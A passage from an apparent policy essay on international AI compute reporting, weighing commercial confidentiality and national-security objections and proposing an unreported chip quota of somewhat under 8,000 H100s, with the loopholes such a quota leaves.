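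Companies also have reason to worry about what governments would do with the reports. Heim and colleagues mention a 2017 Chinese law that obliges citizens and companies to help the intelligence services, and US orders in 2022 that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. Some customers might avoid providers in countries that report.

Governments could limit the damage by reporting ranges instead of exact figures, or by using code numbers instead of names, as Seferis and Fist suggest. Researchers already publish estimates of how much compute the leading developers use and where. The commercial objection therefore justifies handling the reports carefully, but doesn't seem strong enough to justify refusing them.

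National security is a better reason to refuse, and governments are more likely to insist on it. Few would tell a foreign authority how much compute their armed forces or intelligence services use. But if an agreement exempted all such work, a government could classify a forbidden training run as a defence project.

One compromise would be to let each country leave a quota of chips unreported. The quota could be somewhat below 8,000 H100s, which is about how many it takes to perform 10^26 operations in a year at 40% utilization. Inspectors would count all other chips. Two countries could still reach 10^26 operations by combining their quotas, and one country could do so by training for longer than a year. Military planners would probably also find the quota far too small, since OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.
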